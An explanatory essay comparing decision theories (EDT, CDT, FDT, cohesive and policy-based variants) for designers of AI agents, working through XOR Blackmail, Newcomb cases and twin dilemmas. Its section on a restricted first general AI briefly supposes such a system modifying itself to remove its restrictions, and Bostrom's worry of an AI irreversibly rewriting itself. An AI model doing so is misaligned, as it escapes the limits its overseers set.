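Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking case works only if the agent doesn't know its own desires, which is unrealistic. The statistics also have to come from people who don't decide as the agent does, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking couldn't be evidence of anything. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. A designer has even less reason to worry about it, because she can let her agent read its own goals.

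### A letter about termites

Soares and Levinstein prefer XOR Blackmail because the tickle defence doesn't help there. This is the case in which an honest predictor writes to ask a homeowner for $1,000, but only if her house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. ("XOR" is a programmer's word for "exactly one of the two".)

Suppose he never makes mistakes. For an EDT homeowner who is holding the letter, the expected losses are:

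Pay: the house is sound, so she loses $1,000

Refuse: the house has termites, so she loses $1,000,000

She pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly and was already confident of paying. She refuses only if she starts out certain that she will refuse, because then she can't calculate what follows from paying.

Now consider 1,000 homeowners, 100 of whom have termites. If they are all payers, the predictor writes to the 900 with sound houses and collects $900,000. If they are all refusers, he writes to the 100 with termites and collects nothing. Either way, 100 houses have termites. If t is the chance of termites before any letter arrives, the two policies cost:

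Pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Refuse: t × $1,000,000

Payers therefore lose more on average unless termites are certain. Their payments only change who gets the letter.

An FDT homeowner refuses to pay because her decision affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. In Soares and Levinstein's account, she compares the options with the state of the house held fixed. Paying raises her loss from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000 if there are termites, and from nothing to $1,000 if there are none. A CDT homeowner also refuses, but the two disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If both have termites and have received the letter, the CDT homeowner says that the letter would have come anyway and she would be another $1,000 poorer, although an infallible predictor would then have been wrong. The FDT homeowner says that the predictor wouldn't have sent the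 letter.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford philosophy thesis on AI systems, Barnett considers how a defender of EDT might respond. One-boxers let the prediction vary with their choice, although it lies in the past. The homeowner knows that the letter is true, so she can deduce that she has termites if she refuses. The defender could therefore ask why she should treat the termites as fixed but not the prediction. Barnett answers that the kind of agent she is had a causal influence on the prediction but never on the termites.

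The evidentialist can also point out that, among people who get the letter, all those who pay have sound houses and all those who refuse have termites. One-boxers argue the same way when they point out that they end up richer. This may persuade someone holding the letter, but a designer chooses the agent's policy before any letter exists. At that point, the policy is no evidence about termites, so even a designer who follows EDT should build an agent that refuses.

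### Doing what one would have committed to

An EDT agent that would pay for the letter would therefore, if asked early enough, commit itself to refusing. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) studied how much weight to give to facts like this. In one of its examples, taken from Arntzenius, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 percent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

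If an EDT agent hears that it will win, it backs the Red Sox, because winning that bet pays $2 instead of $1. If it hears that it will lose, it also backs the Red Sox, because it then loses $1 instead of $2. Over ten bets, it can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves it $7 down. A CDT agent ignores the news, backs the Yankees and can expect to finish $7 up. The EDT agent would do as well as the CDT agent if it could commit to a bet before hearing the predictor.

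CDT agents have similar trouble. In a case called Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking or refusing any single piece never changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. An agent that could commit itself to stopping would take perhaps the first hundred pieces.

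Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who described this case, blamed Eve's inability to bind herself rather than her decision theory. Meacham disagrees, because an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different problem. Its success in that problem doesn't excuse the theory's bad advice to Eve. He notes that omniscience would also help, but nobody excuses a theory because its advice would be fine for an omniscient agent.

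He then describes a rule that avoids the trouble without any binding, which he calls cohesive decision theory. The agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start. If a strategy s specifies an act for every decision problem, then

value of s = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all the ways w that the world might be. The agent's initial probability for w, given s, is ic(w : s), and its initial utility for w is iu(w). The colon is deliberately vague. The rule is evidential if the colon is read as ordinary conditional probability, and causal if it is read causally.

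Like FDT, the evidential version backs the Yankees, refuses to pay in response to the letter and takes one box even when both boxes are transparent. The causal version agrees with FDT less often. Meacham imagines a predictor who made her forecast before the agent was born. No commitment by the agent could have influenced that forecast, so a causal agent that can bind itself still takes both boxes. A CDT agent's successor has the same limit with predictions made before it existed.

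Some people object that an agent should act on what it believes now, not on what it believed at the start. Meacham replies that a strategy already accounts for new information, since it can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. He is less definite about where the initial probabilities come from. An agent's literal first beliefs seem an arbitrary choice, so he prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone should have the same initial beliefs, and a designer would have to specify some.

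A second drawback concerns agents that don't always carry out their plans. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. A designer should take this seriously if her agent's later behaviour is unreliable, because the agent will choose its first step as though it were certain to carry out the rest of the plan.

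### Choosing a policy by its effects

Barnett proposes policy-based causal decision theory, which is meant to give FDT's answers without impossible suppositions. He starts with a causal diagram of the usual sort and adds a node for the agent's policy, with arrows to the agent's act and to any forecast of it. A CDT agent evaluates an option by intervening on the act. A policy-based agent intervenes on the policy:

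value of a = Σ P(o | do(policy = "be the kind of agent that does a here")) × u(o)

Here o runs over the outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, being the kind of agent that takes one box causes the predictor to forecast that choice and fill the box, so the agent takes one box. The agent refuses to pay for the letter because its policy has no causal effect on the termites. It smokes because its policy doesn't influence the lesion, though the lesion may influence its policy.

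Schwarz had wondered why FDT doesn't do something like this. He points out that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" is at least possibly true, whereas FDT has the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood. The imagined agent would have been different before the predictor examined it, so the predictor would have modelled that different agent, and there is no need to imagine a computation returning an output other than its actual one.

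A causal theorist will object that an agent in front of the boxes can no longer choose what kind of agent it was last week. Barnett answers that a policy is only a list of what the agent does in each problem, so an agent that is free to choose its act is free to choose its policy. That answer seems inadequate, because the policy in his diagram has to exist early enough to influence the predictor, and a list that the agent completes only when it acts doesn't exist by then. The objection matters less to a designer, who installs a policy before anyone examines the agent.

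Twins, meaning agents that run the same program, are harder to handle. If a company copies one program onto two machines, the original's policy is a cause of what both copies do, so a policy-based agent can cooperate with its copy on ordinary causal grounds. But if two engineers who have never met happen to write the same program, no physical policy is a cause of both programs' choices. Barnett thinks that twins should cooperate because they have the same procedure, but his diagrams contain only physical events and their causes. FDT covers this case with an arrow from the shared computation, but the meaning of that arrow then has to be explained.

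Barnett also tests his rule on a problem that his supervisor, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, suggested. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. If the agent preregistered last year, it gets a $100 discount, but it can't remember whether it did. If p is the probability that it preregistered, signing up is worth

p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100p − $50

so it should sign up only if p is above one half. The best plan last year was to preregister and then sign up, so an agent that always acts out its part of the best plan will sign up even if it almost certainly forgot to preregister. Barnett avoids this by letting the policy cover only the present choice and leaving p alone. If the policy also covered last year's choice, the bad advice would come back. He replies that an agent that is really unsure what it did must treat its earlier act as independent of its policy. A designer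 would still have to tell the agent how much of its own past to treat as up to it.

### Treating the verdicts as promises

The "commitment theory" that a LessWrong writer proposed in July 2026 keeps FDT's advice but treats it as advice about which commitments an agent should make, rather than which acts are rational. On this view, supporters of FDT were really studying commitments all along. One general commitment covers them all: from now on, do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who has made it will pay the driver who saved her life, and will even choose the bomb over a small cost in MacAskill's example. She can admit that these acts are bad for her at the time. She does them as a person keeps a promise, so she doesn't have to believe that she is changing the past.

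This should appeal to a designer who follows CDT, because she can build the commitment into her agent without changing her mind about two-boxing. But most of the difficulty is in working out what would have been "good to have committed to". The proposal's author accepts that this still requires a theory of how other agents' choices would vary with one's own. Also, by causal reasoning, a commitment can only influence predictions made after it. The author thinks this hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted their earlier selves closely enough to notice the difference. It might matter for software, because other people can keep old versions of a program.

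The one-boxing rules compare with FDT as follows:

| | Transparent boxes | XOR Blackmail | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Two boxes | Pays | Refrains, without the tickle defence |
| Cohesive theory, evidential version | One box | Refuses | Refrains, if smokers' strategies are evidence of the lesion |
| Policy-based CDT | One box | Refuses | Smokes |
| FDT | One box | Refuses | Smokes |

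Commitment theory isn't in the table because its answers depend on which theory of counterfactuals one adds to it.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz would keep causal decision theory (CDT) and change what the agent values. He says that if he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent "who cares what happens to others". Such an agent can cooperate with its twin without a new decision theory.

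In the version of the twin prisoner's dilemma with a million dollars at stake, the necessary amount of concern is tiny. Suppose the agent adds its twin's payoff to its own after multiplying it by a weight w. If the twin cooperates, the agent's options are worth:

Cooperate: $1,000,000 + w × $1,000,000

Defect: $1,001,000 + w × $0

If the twin defects, they are worth:

Cooperate: $0 + w × $1,001,000

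Defect: $1,000 + w × $1,000

In both cases, cooperating is better if w × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means w is above 0.001. A CDT agent that cares about its twin a thousandth as much as about itself is indifferent, and one that cares any more than that cooperates whatever it expects the twin to do. The threshold is so low because cooperating gives the twin $1,000,000 and costs the agent only $1,000.

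Other payoffs require a much larger weight. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs run from 0 to 3, w has to be above one half. In Schwarz's example, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess, and a lone confessor goes free while the other serves ten. A prisoner who expects the other to confess will prefer to confess too, unless she cares about the other at least as much as about herself. If she cares equally about both, she is indifferent, since the two serve ten years between them either way. A designer who doesn't know which games her agent will play therefore can't rely on one small weight.

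Unlike an FDT agent, the caring CDT agent also cooperates with strangers whose choices have nothing to do with its own, so they can defect against it every time. Caring about others isn't always enough to coordinate a group either. In the example of ten voters who each gain a million dollars if all ten vote, a CDT agent that cares about everyone equally will still stay at home if it expects one of the others to, because its vote would then cost $1,000 and help nobody.

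The vengeful pride that Schwarz would give the agent against blackmailers has a drawback too. If a blackmailer misjudges the agent and threatens it anyway, the agent refuses and is exposed, much as an FDT agent would be.

Schwarz accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in either version of Newcomb's problem, because nobody there benefits from its restraint. Concern for others also wouldn't stop it from buying the boxes that Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller offers, unless it cared about losing money in some special way. He thinks Newcomb's problem practically never comes up in a world like ours, which is a reasonable view about people but a less safe one about programs that others can copy and test. A designer who disagrees with him about this has much less reason to accept his solution.

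Using goals to repair a decision rule also raises a general worry. A designer wants the agent's goals to describe what she values. If she adds pride or affection to get better results with blackmailers and twins, the agent will act on those motives everywhere else too.

### A causal agent with a small job

The restricted system for which Yudkowsky would accept CDT is the first AI with general abilities. He thought in 2018 that it should carry out one limited task, which was to stop the next such system from destroying the world. Somebody else might build that next system three months later without adequate safeguards. A CDT agent could plausibly do this task if it thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent in every field, and wasn't free to modify itself. If it were free to modify itself, it might remove the other two restrictions.

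Each condition prevents some of the problems CDT agents have. An agent that never thinks about distant civilizations won't give in to their threats, and one that can't rewrite itself won't turn into a successor that nobody has examined. But the restrictions don't protect an agent from a nearby predictor. Someone who obtains the program could still use it to predict the agent's choices and sell it empty boxes, so the designer would also have to control who deals with the agent.

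Even for this modest agent, Yudkowsky thought designers should first understand logical decision theory (LDT), partly because it shows them which lines of thought the agent has to avoid. He also compared the choice to choosing between two methods of sorting a list, mergesort and quicksort. A programmer may sensibly use mergesort because it is easier to debug, but he would trust her more if she understood quicksort and rejected it than if mergesort were the best method she could grasp. He argued that people who write the most sophisticated program they can won't be clever enough to find its faults.

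This is good advice about margins of error, but it gives no standard for how much understanding is enough. Waiting for a complete theory of logical counterfactuals might take a long time, and the restricted agent is attractive partly because it could be ready sooner.

### Leaving the question to the AI

Designers might instead have a capable system find the right decision theory, an option that Soares and Fallenstein considered with some doubts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also discussed it in his 2014 book on superintelligence. He thought people might well choose the wrong theory, since they had only recently discovered many of the problems with the popular ones, and that the mistake could be disastrous. But an AI searching for the right theory would need an interim rule to follow, and under that rule it might do something irreversible, such as permanently rewriting itself to follow a bad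 theory. Bostrom suggested that the interim rule could be deliberately simple, ignoring exotic considerations until a better rule replaces it.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), has made a stronger case for delegation. In 2019, he argued that any decision theory people invent may have flaws that other agents can exploit, for instance in how it bargains or how quickly it makes commitments. He concluded that a superhuman system should spend its computing power on philosophy before it spends any significant amount on acting according to a particular theory. It could look for flaws in the candidate theories, and start acting once it concluded from its own philosophical work that it should.

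Dai's proposal needs an AI that can question the standard by which it judges decision theories. Being good at getting what it wants isn't enough, because a CDT agent that improves itself doesn't end up with FDT. If such an agent chooses a theory by comparing the causal effects of adopting each, it is using CDT to make the choice.

In 2012, Yudkowsky explained why he didn't trust plans of this sort. People may know what calculation would solve an ordinary hard problem but be unable to do that much computing, whereas philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure gives the right answer. He compared the plan to asking for a program that needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will. Anyone who knew that the program would give the right answer would probably understand the problem well enough to solve it with much less computing.

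That objection is strong against a designer who claims to know in advance that the AI's answer will be correct, but weaker against one who only expects the AI to do better than she would. People often have good reason to trust an expert whose method they couldn't reproduce, but they can usually check the expert's past answers. Decision theory has no agreed list of correct answers to check the AI's answers against.

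Dai considers bad philosophy by an AI a serious risk. He worries more that the AI would make a subtle mistake than that it would settle on plain CDT. For example, it might lose a commitment race by spending too long simulating another agent before deciding.

### Splitting the difference

A designer who can't decide between the theories could build an agent that is also undecided. Suppose it gives EDT a probability of c and CDT the rest, and weighs each theory's advice by how much is at stake according to that theory. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box is better by $979,000 according to EDT and worse by $1,000 according to CDT. The agent takes one box if

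c × $979,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

which holds if c is above about 0.001. An agent that is almost sure that CDT is correct will therefore still take one box.

In 2021, MacAskill and four co-authors argued that this kind of reasoning can favour EDT even for someone who thinks CDT more likely to be true. If many agents' decisions are correlated with one's own, the stakes are much larger according to EDT, because it counts what all of them will probably do, while CDT counts only what one's own act brings about. Suppose a thousand agents face the same Newcomb's problem, all of them will almost certainly choose alike, and each wants all of them to win. The stakes according to EDT are then a thousand times as large as they would be for one agent alone, and the agent takes one box if it gives EDT a probability of more than about one in a million.

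The calculation assumes that one can compare how much a dollar counts under one theory with how much it counts under the other, which not everyone accepts. It also means that a theory the agent thinks is almost certainly false can determine what the agent does, whenever the stakes under that theory are large enough.

XOR Blackmail shows the danger for a designer who adds a little EDT as insurance. A homeowner who has the letter does better by $999,000 if she pays, according to EDT, and worse by $1,000, according to CDT. An agent that weighs the theories in this way therefore pays if it gives EDT a probability above 0.001. Anyone able to predict that agent could charge it $1,000 for good news.
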